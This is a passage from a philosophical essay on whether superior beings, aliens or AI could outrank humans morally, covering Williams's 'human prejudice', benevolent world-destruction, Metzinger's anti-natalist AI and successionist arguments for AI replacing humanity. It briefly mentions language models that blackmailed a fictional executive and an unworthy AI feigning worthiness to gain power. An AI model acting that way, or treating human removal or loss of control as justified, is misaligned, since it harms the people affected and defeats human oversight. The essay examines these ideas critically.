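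McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, considers how such a difference could affect when killing is justified. Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to benefit others, except in extreme cases. Suppose we may kill one innocent person if it is the only way to save about 1,000 others from murder. McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of any animal, and who live longer and can have much better lives. He finds it plausible that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons would be enough to justify killing one human, while killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 humans.

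McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely having more of our present abilities wouldn't raise anyone's status. But supra-persons might have new abilities, such as directly experiencing what others feel while thinking about it from their own point of view. That could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. McMahan admits that such speculations prove nothing, but he finds it "too congenial to be true" that there is a single threshold with all of us above it and all animals below it.

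If a higher moral status depends on an ability we lack, we may be unable to describe that ability. *Superhuman Moral Standing* compares us to sea turtles, which could never understand cryptocurrency. Agar thinks we could instead rely on the judgement of wiser beings, as he trusts mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. He also expects those beings to find a status above ours, because we already know of three levels: rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. This is weak evidence, since there could be three levels without a fourth.

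The philosopher David Wasserman, in a reply to Agar, doubts that enhanced beings would conclude that they outrank us, or that we would have good reason to believe them if they did. People have slowly come to agree about slavery and women's rights, but that doesn't show that experts can settle moral questions as they settle mathematical ones. The experts in Agar's example would also benefit from ruling that they mattered more than us, because it would give them priority over us, whereas mathematicians gain nothing from 0.999… being equal to 1.

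A superior mind might also get extra weight without having higher status. *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes a hypothetical AI that can split into a hundred copies and later merge. Even if everyone counts equally, it isn't clear whether this AI counts as one, a hundred or something in between.

### Coming second or becoming a resource

Even if a higher status is possible, it might affect us only in emergencies. On McMahan's numbers, killing one of us would still require at least 900 lives to be at stake, and our protection against other humans would be as strong as before. Removing humanity would be very hard to justify. If the same rate applied to whole populations, killing eight billion humans would be permissible only if it were necessary to save about 7.2 trillion supra-persons. (Digital minds that could copy themselves might reach that number, which is another reason to limit copying.)

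Agar also fears a worse case than emergencies, "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing someone would greatly benefit others. Doctors may not kill one person to find a cure for others, but many people think they may kill monkeys to do so. Agar thinks enhanced beings might be entitled to treat us as we treat the monkeys. If they had developed from humans, we might be especially useful for studying their diseases. We might not share in the benefits, just as monkeys aren't given the treatments that experiments on them make possible.

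Agar's argument depends on why it is wrong to sacrifice a person for such benefits. One explanation is that persons can reason about what to do. We would keep that ability, and so our protection, whoever else came into existence. The other is that nobody involved has higher status than a person, in which case we would lose our protection when superior beings arrived. Agar prefers the second explanation because we already use beings of lower status to benefit those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits and test drugs on monkeys. But carrots can't reason, and monkeys are usually thought unable to reason in the way that makes someone a person, so these examples fit both explanations equally well. To tell the explanations apart, we would need a case in which persons had the lower status, and there has never been one.

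Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in moral status might matter only in emergencies. Agar expects a large difference, because the differences between rocks, animals and persons are large. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that enhanced beings would have lower moral status than we do. Gray ties status to vulnerability, and expects that enhanced beings could control their moods and turn down their pain. This view would reassure us, but it implies that people born unable to feel pain matter less, which hardly anyone believes.

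We might have to choose whom to save before settling any of this. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) describes a rescuer who can save either a human or an enhanced being that may or may not have higher status. Saving the human might be wrong, but saving the enhanced being can't be, since at worst the two are equals, so the rescuer should let the human die. This argument works only if there is no chance that the human has the higher status. There may well be such a chance with an AI, because it might feel nothing and have no moral status.

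Agar concludes that people should not create beings with higher status than ours, because nobody has a duty to create them and, once they existed, their needs would come before ours. The philosopher Ingmar Persson accused him of bias, arguing that we would have no complaint against such beings if they treated us only as morality requires. Agar replied that he was giving priority to the worst off, who would probably be ordinary humans. Others think creating superior beings would be worthwhile even if they replaced us.

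### What if we were the animals?

People who think that superior intelligence entitles humans to use animals have a particular problem with superior minds. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Humans may kill animals for food and experiment on them because humans are far more intelligent.
2. Another mind could be as far above humans as humans are above animals.
3. That mind may therefore kill humans for food and experiment on them.

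McGinn thinks people miss this because they regard human dominance as part of the natural order, as a child from a comfortable family may assume everyone lives that way. He calls our dominance luck. If powerful aliens had lived on the Moon, we might already be at their mercy. Vampire stories show what it would be like for humans to be a herd. He also sketches a film set two million years from now, in which humans have declined and apes have private jets. Some unscrupulous gorillas sell humans to laboratories and slaughterhouses, and want the trade legalized. Their propaganda is easy to write because every ape has read about what humans did to apes. McGinn would like our descendants to be able to say that we stopped before anyone forced us to.

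Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* discusses a similar story from the other side, since the group defends research on animals. The Gorgons are aliens to whom our cities look like ant mounds, and they are debating whether to perform harmful experiments on us. The essay argues that intelligence matters less than moral agency, the ability to understand shared rules and choose to follow them. If the Gorgons were moral agents, they would recognise us as fellow agents and leave us alone. Otherwise they would be like lions, and asking what they thought was permissible would be pointless.

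This blocks the inference, but babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities aren't moral agents either. McMahan notes that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human, but nobody suggests doing this to a human whose mental abilities are no greater than the chimpanzee's. Moral agency may also come in degrees. In the essay's comments, Robert C. Jones asks whether teenagers have it. The author replies that once someone understands the rules and controls their own actions, they can't be more of a moral agent. That seems too generous to humans. People often know what is right and fail to do it, or convince themselves that whatever suits them is fair. A being that never did either might consider us about as reliable as a well-trained dog.

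Another reply is that all humans have full status because they are human. This protects babies, but it gives the Gorgons no reason to spare us, because they can say the same about being Gorgons. Whether loyalty to one's own species can be defended is a separate question. The reply would also exclude some beings most of us would want to protect. McMahan imagines a chimpanzee that acquires the mind of a ten-year-old child. It seems wrong to experiment on it, although it is still a chimpanzee.

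We could instead give up the idea that some sentient beings have higher status than others. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. On this view, a Gorgon would be wrong to dismiss our pain because we are bad at mathematics, but we would also be wrong to dismiss a pig's, and most people who eat meat would have to stop. McMahan thinks they should, since he regards the extra pleasure of a meal with meat as trivial. Equal consideration also doesn't protect us from the utility monster, whose interests could still outweigh ours because it has more to gain.

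Even someone who accepts the conclusion that the Gorgons may use us need not accept that they may remove us. Many people who eat beef and support animal experiments would be horrified if someone set out to exterminate chimpanzees. Gorgons who followed the same rules might put some of us in laboratories and others in nature reserves, but they would need a further reason to wipe us out. That is only slightly comforting, since humans have unintentionally driven many species to extinction by taking their habitat.

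## If wiser beings judged the world better without us, should we agree?

Benevolence could give beings like the Gorgons a reason to wipe us out. In *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published posthumously in 2006, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines aliens who wish us well, know a great deal about us, and conclude that we must change or be removed.

### Remaking and removal

In the milder version of Williams's story, nobody dies. The aliens are kind, reasonable and moderately good-looking. They have been much more successful than us at running peaceful societies, and have found that too much "species-self-assertion" or cultural independence is destabilising. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, where necessary, some of our other peculiarities. Williams asks whether people who reject loyalty to their species would want to join these aliens on principle, and not just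 because resistance would fail.

In the harsher version, the aliens decide that our prejudices are incurable and that things will never get better in this part of the universe "until we are removed". People who believe in universal moral principles might agree, and if they hesitated, they couldn't be sure their reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. At that point, Williams thinks, the only question left is "Which side are you on?" He doesn't say that wise aliens would think this, or that everyone who believes in universal moral principles would have to agree with them.

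Critics tend to discuss only removing humans, not remaking them. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, makes this complaint about the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who treats remaking as if the aliens would take away only our bias towards our own species. The two cases need separate answers, because a right to life is a good objection to being killed but doesn't protect anyone from being made less quarrelsome. We might be glad of the change afterwards, but the aliens would have produced that gladness too, so it would be poor evidence that they were right.

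### Important to whom?

Williams's case for resisting starts from the claim that there is no cosmic scale of importance on which humans could rank high or low. Many Renaissance writers thought humans were the finest things in creation. Martin Luther thought they were wretched sinners whose fall mattered enormously. Williams thinks people repeat the old mistake when they say, as they now often do, that we are insignificant specks. That view sounds more modest, but it still assumes a cosmic scale and puts us very low on it. Someone who puts humans first needs to claim only that humans matter more to us.

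Critics such as Peter Singer call this speciesism, which means giving a being more or less weight because of its species, and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams thinks the attitudes work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, mentioning someone's race wasn't enough, so they added false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send the fire brigade without asking what they are like. Williams admits that this doesn't prove we aren't prejudiced, since the prejudice might be very deep.

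He then asks the critics to justify their own standard. Many of them think that what matters is being a person, which they define by abilities such as rationality or awareness of oneself as existing over time. If these abilities matter because we value them, then human beings matter too, because we also value human beings. If the critics say instead that a world with rational beings is simply better, whatever anyone thinks, they are relying on the cosmic scale again.

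Williams compares the humans who would resist the aliens to a people defending its culture against a stronger group that wants to absorb it. They would appeal to loyalty to their species, which he thinks is already one of our ethical ideas. We seldom need to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply. He knows that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, and he accepts that opponents of speciesism are often right about particular ways we treat animals.

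Williams seems to be right that people can favour humans without believing that the universe does. But a racist could also say that his own race matters more to him, so Williams still has to explain why loyalty to a species is any better.

### Is species a better reason than race?

Savulescu thinks it is no better. According to Grau, Savulescu points out that racists could have treated race as a basic reason, without inventing claims about intelligence. He also calls species membership arbitrary, because it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom, and neither has any moral importance in itself. If we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't mind much, which suggests to Savulescu that species isn't what we care about.

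Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have worked, not how they might have. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it doesn't help much, because a racist who gives no reasons is no better than one who gives bad reasons.

His answer about the silicon people is stronger. Following the philosophers Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita, he argues that what matters is the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics and already has moral content. Silicon people who had always lived among us would count as human in that sense. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau notes that Patrone too thinks Williams had more than biology in mind.

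One of Diamond's examples, which Grau borrows, is that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't reason or feel, so a theory based only on such abilities has trouble explaining why we hold funerals for the dead rather than eat them. Diamond (2018), *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that critics including Singer and Jeff McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay, and connects it to his wider criticism of moral theories. If that connection is right, Williams was doubting that we need a single test of moral status, rather than proposing "human" as a better test than "rational".

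But if the everyday idea of a human being can include silicon people because they have lived, worked and married among us, it might eventually include aliens who did the same. Our loyalty would then be to those who share our lives, whatever their species.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, test a similar idea by imagining two fires. In the first, we can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly alien with all the abilities of a person, and they think we must save the alien. In the second, the human is a person too, and they think we may choose the human. The reason could be that humans share a biological and cultural history in which they developed the abilities that separate them from other animals. But Pugh and colleagues consider this a weak reason that applies only once we have met our duties to persons of every kind, and they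 worry that it may be mere bias. Such a weak reason couldn't justify a war against aliens who were right about everything else, even if it could break a tie between two people in a fire.

McMahan argues for another limit in *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor. He argues that special relationships strengthen our reasons to help people but make little difference to our reasons not to harm them. A father may save his own daughter before a stranger, but he has almost as much reason not to kill the stranger as not to kill her. He also thinks belonging to the same species is one of the weakest relationships, about as significant as belonging to the same race.

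### Could the aliens be loyal too?

If loyalty to one's species is a good reason for us, it should be a good reason for the aliens too. On Williams's view, there is no higher standpoint from which to decide whose loyalty counts for more. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and so was he when he struck it down. Williams thinks that if aliens wanted to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights.

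Stirner's position lets us fight back but gives us no grounds for complaint. That is a lot to give up, because most people would want to say the aliens had wronged them. McMahan's distinction between helping and harming restores those grounds. If he is right, loyalty might allow aliens to rescue one another before us, or to keep their best medicines for themselves, but it wouldn't allow them to kill us, any more than our own loyalty would allow us to kill peaceful visitors.

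However, the aliens in Williams's story don't appeal to loyalty. They want what is best for everyone, and might be willing to disappear themselves if they were the ones causing the trouble. In their case, we need to know whether a better world would justify removing people who want to stay.

### Resisting without species loyalty

In a passage that Grau quotes, Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would see no alternative to removing humanity. But if that really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should reject our tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

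Savulescu thinks we could resist out of self-interest, even if morality told us to give up our lives, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether people who believe in universal moral principles could use those principles to justify resistance.

Humans could be entitled to resist removal even if the world would be better without us. Suppose a surgeon can save five patients by killing a sixth and sharing out her organs. The sixth patient may refuse, and may fight the surgeon off, although five lives are more than one. Her right not to be killed for other people's benefit is enough to justify this, without loyalty to any group. The same right would protect humans from the aliens, and it needn't be a prejudice in our own favour. We can check by asking whether it would be wrong for the aliens to remove some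 other peaceful species to improve the world. If we would object to that too, we aren't just making an exception for ourselves.

The aliens could reply that, unlike the patient, we aren't innocent. If our prejudices will go on hurting others, the aliens might say they are defending the victims, as a police officer may shoot a gunman. This could justify stopping the humans who do the harm, if nothing gentler would work. But it wouldn't justify killing babies, and beings who can cross interstellar space could probably find something gentler, such as keeping us on Earth.

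Rights may also give way when enough is at stake. Anyone who would kill one innocent person to save 1,000 others, as in McMahan's example, can't rule out that removing us would be justified in some imaginable case. They can only insist that the benefit be enormous and that there be no other way to get it.

Humanity could also end without anyone's rights being violated. The aliens might persuade everyone to stop having children. Or they might change us slowly by opening excellent schools, until our great-grandchildren had no interest in anything we would recognise as human culture. If everybody agrees to this, we have little argument against it based on rights. Loyalty to humanity, or love of particular human things, could explain why it would still be a loss. We may therefore need something like Williams's premise to object to a gentle and voluntary disappearance, even though we don't need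 it to resist a massacre.

### The observer who feels everything

Williams also attacks the idea of judging human life from outside. Utilitarians often explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer, who knows everything and cares equally about everyone's suffering. Williams says this observer would feel every injury, illness and bereavement on Earth, including those of animals, as vividly as its own. He calls this "an unendurable nightmare", and says that if we adequately grasped it and acted on it, we would "annihilate the planet", along with any others that contained as much suffering. He concludes that we can't care equally about all suffering and stay sane, and that we should instead start from the sympathies we have and extend them, including to animals.

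Singer and Savulescu give the same reply. They say this is an objection only to negative utilitarianism, which gives happiness no weight. An observer who also took in all the world's happiness would want to destroy the world only if the suffering outweighed the happiness, and Singer thinks only an extreme pessimist would assume that it does.

Grau thinks Williams deliberately chose the simplest kind of observer, because his point applies to every kind. A mind that felt all the world's pain would be in torment, and feeling the world's pleasures too would be little consolation. Grau compares this to a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a world where people were happy in the end if it meant torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not.

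Grau's defence makes the ideal observer look like a bad guide, since nobody judges well in unbearable pain, so its wish to destroy the planet is no guide for us either. A doctor setting a bone without anaesthetic should finish even if the patient begs them to stop. Alyosha's answer also counts against the aliens. If he won't base a happy world on the death of one child, he would presumably refuse to base a better one on the deaths of billions, even painless ones.

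### When kindness is the danger

The philosopher Karl Popper suggested that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering for all, instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. R. N. Smart challenged this idea in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), half a century before Williams's essay, by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before they died, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart called such a ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and thought that using the weapon would be plainly wicked.

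Popper also believed in tolerance and opposed tyranny, and blowing up the world could count as tyrannical. Smart replied that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and no one would be left to be miserable after the explosion. This reply overlooks that someone may think it is wrong to rule people against their will even if it never makes them miserable. J. J. C. Smart, in his own *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), thought that charity should stop us from reading Popper as the kind of negative utilitarian his brother had described.

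Counting happiness as well as suffering rules out Smart's explosion as long as the lives it would end contain more happiness than suffering. But Knutsson (2017) points out in *The World Destruction Argument* that traditional utilitarianism, which gives the two equal weight, would still recommend killing everybody, even in a paradise, if this allowed slightly happier beings to take their place. In the table's invented example, the aliens can leave us alone, remove us, or replace us with a larger and livelier population.

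| | Leave us alone | Remove us | Replace us |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Happiness** | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| **Suffering** | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **Happiness minus suffering** | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| **Happiness minus three times suffering** | 6 | 0 | 5 |

A negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, would remove us. A traditional utilitarian, who subtracts suffering from happiness, would replace us. Someone who thinks suffering matters three times as much as happiness would leave us alone. If suffering matters *w* times as much as happiness, leaving us alone scores 9 − *w* and replacing us scores 20 − 5*w*, so we are safe only when *w* is between 2.75 and 9. On all these views, whether the aliens spare us depends on totals that could easily have been different. A right not to be killed would rule out both killing and replacing us whatever the totals were, unless very large benefits could override it.

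Knutsson thinks killing people to prevent suffering would be less objectionable than killing them to create more happiness. We already accept some killing to prevent suffering, such as putting down an injured animal. He also holds that happiness has no positive value to weigh against suffering, because he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral. At the high points of his life, he mostly felt relief. Many people would describe their best moments differently, and Knutsson suspects the disagreement is partly about how to label experiences.

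### An AI that would spare us from existing

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) gives the role of the wise aliens to an AI. His imagined superintelligence knows more than all of humanity, and people accept it as an authority on ethics. It fully respects our interests and the values we gave it, so it isn't misaligned. By studying our minds, it discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise. It also notices that suffering feels urgent in a way that happiness doesn't, and that most people already think helping someone in pain matters more than making a contented person happier. It infers that our own values put reducing suffering first. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on this planet.

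Metzinger thinks we would be unable to accept that the world would be better without us, because evolution has given us an "existence bias" that makes us do almost anything to go on living. He expects humans to immediately declare war on a machine that reached this conclusion.

Metzinger wants to show that a mind could come to favour our disappearance out of compassion, without malice or a programming error. He isn't predicting that this will happen, and the conclusion doesn't call for killing. Yampolskiy's superintelligence killed everyone to end suffering, but Metzinger's AI could instead try to persuade us to stop having children, which is generally all that anti-natalists want.

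The argument depends on several claims that people can reject. Metzinger himself says that the AI's discovery about suffering might be false, and that the AI might make it false by redesigning our brains so that our lives went well. The argument would then support changing us rather than removing us, though wild animals would still suffer. Nobody can suffer from not existing, but nobody can enjoy it either, and people who are already alive would lose whatever good the rest of their lives held. The argument also requires suffering to have priority over happiness. Many people do feel that relieving pain is more urgent than adding pleasure, but they can feel this and still think that a good life is worth the minor pains in it.

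The idea of an existence bias is also open to doubt. Someone who wants to live because they expect more pleasure than they will get is making a mistake. But a mountaineer may know that a climb will be mostly cold, frightening and exhausting, and still want to do it. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor sees some merit in the idea, but objects that looking only at suffering and happiness leaves out people's goals and the meaning they find in life. If staying alive is one of the things a person values, wanting to live isn't obviously a bias.

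Gloor mainly objects that the AI's conclusion would depend on what its makers meant by "ethics". If they told it to infer our values from the choices we make, it would never find that our wish to live was a mistake, because it would count that wish as one of our values. If they told it to work out what we would want if we were better informed and more consistent, it might reach Metzinger's conclusion, but there are many ways to make inconsistent values consistent, and they lead to different results.

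We might accept the answer anyway if the AI could convince us by honest argument that it followed from what we care about. Gloor asks what we should do if it couldn't. We could trust that we had set the AI up properly and accept that we were too short-sighted to see that it was right, or we could trust our own view that the outcome was unacceptable. He also considers ruling out such a conclusion in advance, so that the AI could never treat our wish to go on existing as a bias.

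Even a mind that accepted the case for removing us would have a reason to wait, because it could remove us later but could not bring us back. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years, and a century of further study would reveal any mistake in the case. Waiting that century would give up one ten-thousandth of the benefit of removing us if the case is right, but would avoid all of the harm if it is wrong. If a wrong removal would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the mind should act immediately only if it is more than 99.99% sure.

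## Why do some people welcome the replacement of humanity by AI?

Some people would accept a world without humans if something better took our place. Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, replace us. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), such ideas have gradually gained momentum in recent years. Their best-known advocates don't call for killing anyone. Supporters and critics often misunderstand each other because they use "replacement" for very different outcomes.

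### Four outcomes

| | People alive at the time | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| **AI kills humans** | Die against their will | None |
| **Humans choose to die out** | Live out their lives | None |
| **Humans change into something else** | Become, for example, software | Descendants who may not be human |
| **Humans lose control** | Live on under AI | Humans, also under AI |

A person could be horrified by the first outcome and hope for the third. The third may not even count as extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but software copies of human minds survived. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, goes further and asks why "us" couldn't include superintelligent AI systems. If it could, humanity might survive without any human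 beings, though that would be little comfort to someone who wanted human descendants.

If humans peacefully gave up control, they could not stop an AI that later decided to kill them.

### Children, successors and speciesists

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism a friendly image by describing future intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit our culture instead of our genes. The book also describes people replacing themselves with digital copies of their own minds, which is transformation rather than succession. Parents often hope that their children will surpass them, but children don't usually displace parents and relatives who are still alive.

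The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. This is a reason to create them, but we could do so without replacing humanity.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks AI or "augmented humans" will inevitably succeed humanity. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no government or organisation acts for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

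The first reason is weaker than it looks. In 1987, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though there was no world government. An agreement on AI would be possible but harder, because it would mean giving up far more money and power. The fourth reason doesn't always hold among humans, since physicists, for example, rarely run countries, but a superintelligence would have a much larger advantage.

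Even if succession is inevitable, we need a separate reason to welcome it. Sutton's reason is that designed minds would begin a new stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He would like us to be proud of them, and thinks we can choose whether to see them as our offspring or as strangers. In *The future of AI* (2026), he recommends embracing this change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Patel replied that kinship is not enough reason to welcome successors, because nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were human. Sutton agreed that any change should be voluntary.

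Daniel Faggella, another advocate, asks for a "worthy successor". Samuel explains in *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* that this means an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts Faggella among the successionists who explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans. His condition that the successor be worthy rules out most of the AIs that might replace us. But someone must judge whether an AI is worthy, and an unworthy AI that wanted power would have a strong reason to appear worthy.

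Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step", according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). The phrase comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*. The entrepreneur Elon Musk says that Page called him a "speciesist" at a birthday party for worrying about AI safety. Tegmark, who was present, also writes in *Life 3.0* that Page called Musk "speciesist". A Chinese post by 历史的进城 (2026), *马斯克回顾创办OpenAI初心，因担忧AI安全被佩奇怒斥*, repeats the story as part of Musk's explanation of why he helped found OpenAI. Page's accusation assumes that AI systems have interests of their own, since only something with interests can be treated unfairly.

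AI Frontiers divides successionists into utilitarians, who want more welfare, and accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use. Some accelerationists say we should follow the "will of the universe". But if AI displaced humans, that would not show that it was better than them.

### Shiller's argument

The most careful case comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. It has five premises and a conclusion:

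1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human flaws such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. The land, energy and materials that support humans could then support artificial creatures with much better lives.
4. If we can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if that changes who will exist.
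5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, at a comparatively low cost to people alive now.
6. So we should bring about our own extinction and leave our resources to the artificial creatures.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation would be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He calls this "the good and decent thing" to do, but he doesn't claim that we have a duty to do it or that anyone should stop people from having children.

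Shiller defends the fourth premise by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Heavy pollution seems wrong for this reason. But pollution also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people in the polluted future would not have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, it hasn't made any of them worse off. Shiller argues that the pollution must instead be wrong because it leads to less welfare than we could have brought about, and that refusing to create happier successors would be wrong for the same reason.

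He also considers whether we should improve humans instead. He thinks designing new minds will probably be easier than repairing old bodies, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. If humans add something valuable to the world's diversity, he suggests, a few small communities might be enough.

Shiller invites anyone who finds the conclusion absurd to say which premise is false.

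### Would the successors feel anything?

If the first premise is wrong, replacement could end all the welfare on Earth. Shiller finds it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. But he warns that relying on this doubt leaves the moral question unanswered, because a better theory of consciousness might remove the doubt.

For now, there is serious doubt about whether AI systems feel joy. We can't settle this just by asking, because an AI that has learned from human writing can describe joy beautifully whether or not it feels any.

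Someone who maximises expected welfare could favour replacing humans even if the successors had only a small chance of being conscious. Suppose the successors would have a thousand times as much welfare as humans if they were conscious, and none if they weren't. At a 1% chance of consciousness, replacement multiplies expected welfare by ten, but it also brings a 99% chance that nobody is left to enjoy anything. Shiller assumes that the successors would be conscious, so he isn't recommending this gamble.

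The second premise looks too optimistic as well. The language models that blackmailed a fictional executive came from companies that were trying to make them helpful and harmless.

### Do better lives justify giving up ours?

Many people think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create happy people. On a strict version of this view, one future is better than another only if it is better for somebody in particular. The fourth premise then fails, because if we don't create blissful AIs, there is nobody to miss out. Unfortunately, the usual objection to pollution also fails when the people it affects would not have existed without it and have lives worth living.

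The philosopher Frank Hong wants to resist replacement without going that far. He shows how hard this is for anyone who judges futures only by welfare. If ten AIs, each with a hundred times as much welfare, replaced one happy human, both total and average welfare would rise. Views that give extra weight to the worst off also favour the swap, since every AI would be better off than the human was. If every such swap improves the world, we should continue until no humans are left.

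Hong's solution is to count groups as well as individuals. He imagines a choice between a nature reserve that gives 100 polar bears 5 units of welfare each and a shopping mall that gives 1,000 people 1 unit each. The mall would produce twice as much welfare but wipe out the bears, and many people would choose the reserve. Hong thinks a unit of welfare may do more good when it goes to a group that has little.

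To model this, he takes the square root of each group's total welfare and adds the results. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and AIs get 1,000 units of welfare from each while humans get 1. If humans receive *x* units of resources and AIs receive the rest, the value of the outcome is √*x* + √(1,000(100 − *x*)).

| Humans' share | Value from humans | Value from AIs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
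| Nothing | 0 | 316.23 | 316.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 | 316.07 | 316.39 |
| 50% | 7.07 | 223.61 | 230.68 |

The best share for humans is about 0.1%. If AIs were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, it would be 0.01%, the share Shulman and Bostrom suggested. With logarithms instead of square roots, the two groups should split everything equally, however efficient the AIs are.

Hong's approach can justify almost any share, depending on the curve. With a square-root curve, keeping humans improves the outcome by only about 0.05%, which a small benefit elsewhere could outweigh. The result also depends on what counts as a group. If each individual counts as a separate group, or humans and AIs form a single group, replacement again gives the better outcome. Hong replies that groups matter when they help explain large differences in welfare, as the division between humans and AIs would.

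Hong must also avoid the conclusion that we could improve the world by inventing new groups, so he adopts a rule that we can't compare populations containing different groups. We would then have no reason to create the AIs in the first place, as he intends. But the rule also implies that creating a new group by oppressing people doesn't make the world worse, which he admits is an unwelcome consequence.

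*Eigenism* (2026) proposes another way to resist what it calls the "temptation of replacement". As AI Frontiers describes the theory, each individual should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This rule protects humans while humans make the decisions, but an AI with close ties to other AIs could use it to favour them.

People's right not to be killed is already a reason to object to the first outcome. These theories matter for the second, in which nobody dies early and the only question is who will succeed the current generation.

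### Who could agree for everyone?

Shiller's restrictions make extinction much harder than he suggests. If 99% of humanity had no more children, and the remaining 1%, about 83 million people, had three per couple, each generation would be one and a half times as large as the last. The population would return to 8.3 billion in about eleven or twelve generations, or roughly 350 years. Humanity will therefore probably not die out unless people are forbidden to have children, in which case its extinction would no longer be voluntary.

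A majority vote wouldn't solve this. Voters can decide how to spend a country's taxes, but most people don't think a majority can decide that a minority must have no descendants. Future artificial creatures can't vote either, because the dispute is about whether they will exist.

Advocates of replacement could answer that nobody consented to the present arrangement either. Sutton points out that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, but that is a much better reason to give them more influence than to take away what they have.

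### Replaced by strangers or by ourselves

Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that journalists who use the term miss a larger group. Successionists would let AIs with no human ancestry take over. Others reject that future but want transformed humans, perhaps minds copied into computers, to take over instead. In Torres's view, both groups would accept the end of our biological species and disagree only about what should replace it.

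Torres distinguishes the view that ordinary humans should disappear (replacement) from the view that they could live alongside the new beings (coexistence). But Torres thinks coexistence would soon turn into replacement, because ordinary humans would be useless and consume resources.

Torres is right that the label is too narrow. Someone who would fight to stop an AI takeover may still hope for a future without biological humans. The prediction about coexistence is less convincing because it repeats the argument from indifference, which fails if the stronger side cares even slightly about humans and sparing them takes few resources. Beings who used to be human and had human parents seem more likely to care than an AI built from scratch.

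Torres also reads a lot into what technology leaders say. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say that our species should die out, but still sees the remark as part of an agenda that would end in replacement. But someone who wants a new body may not want everyone else to lose theirs.

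### Handing over control

In November 2026 the argument turned to the fourth outcome. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes "handoverism", the idea that humanity survives but entrusts its future to AI. She keeps this apart from wanting extinction, a view she considers uncommon. (One of her examples is an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, which calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer's main software. Musk has used the same comparison.)

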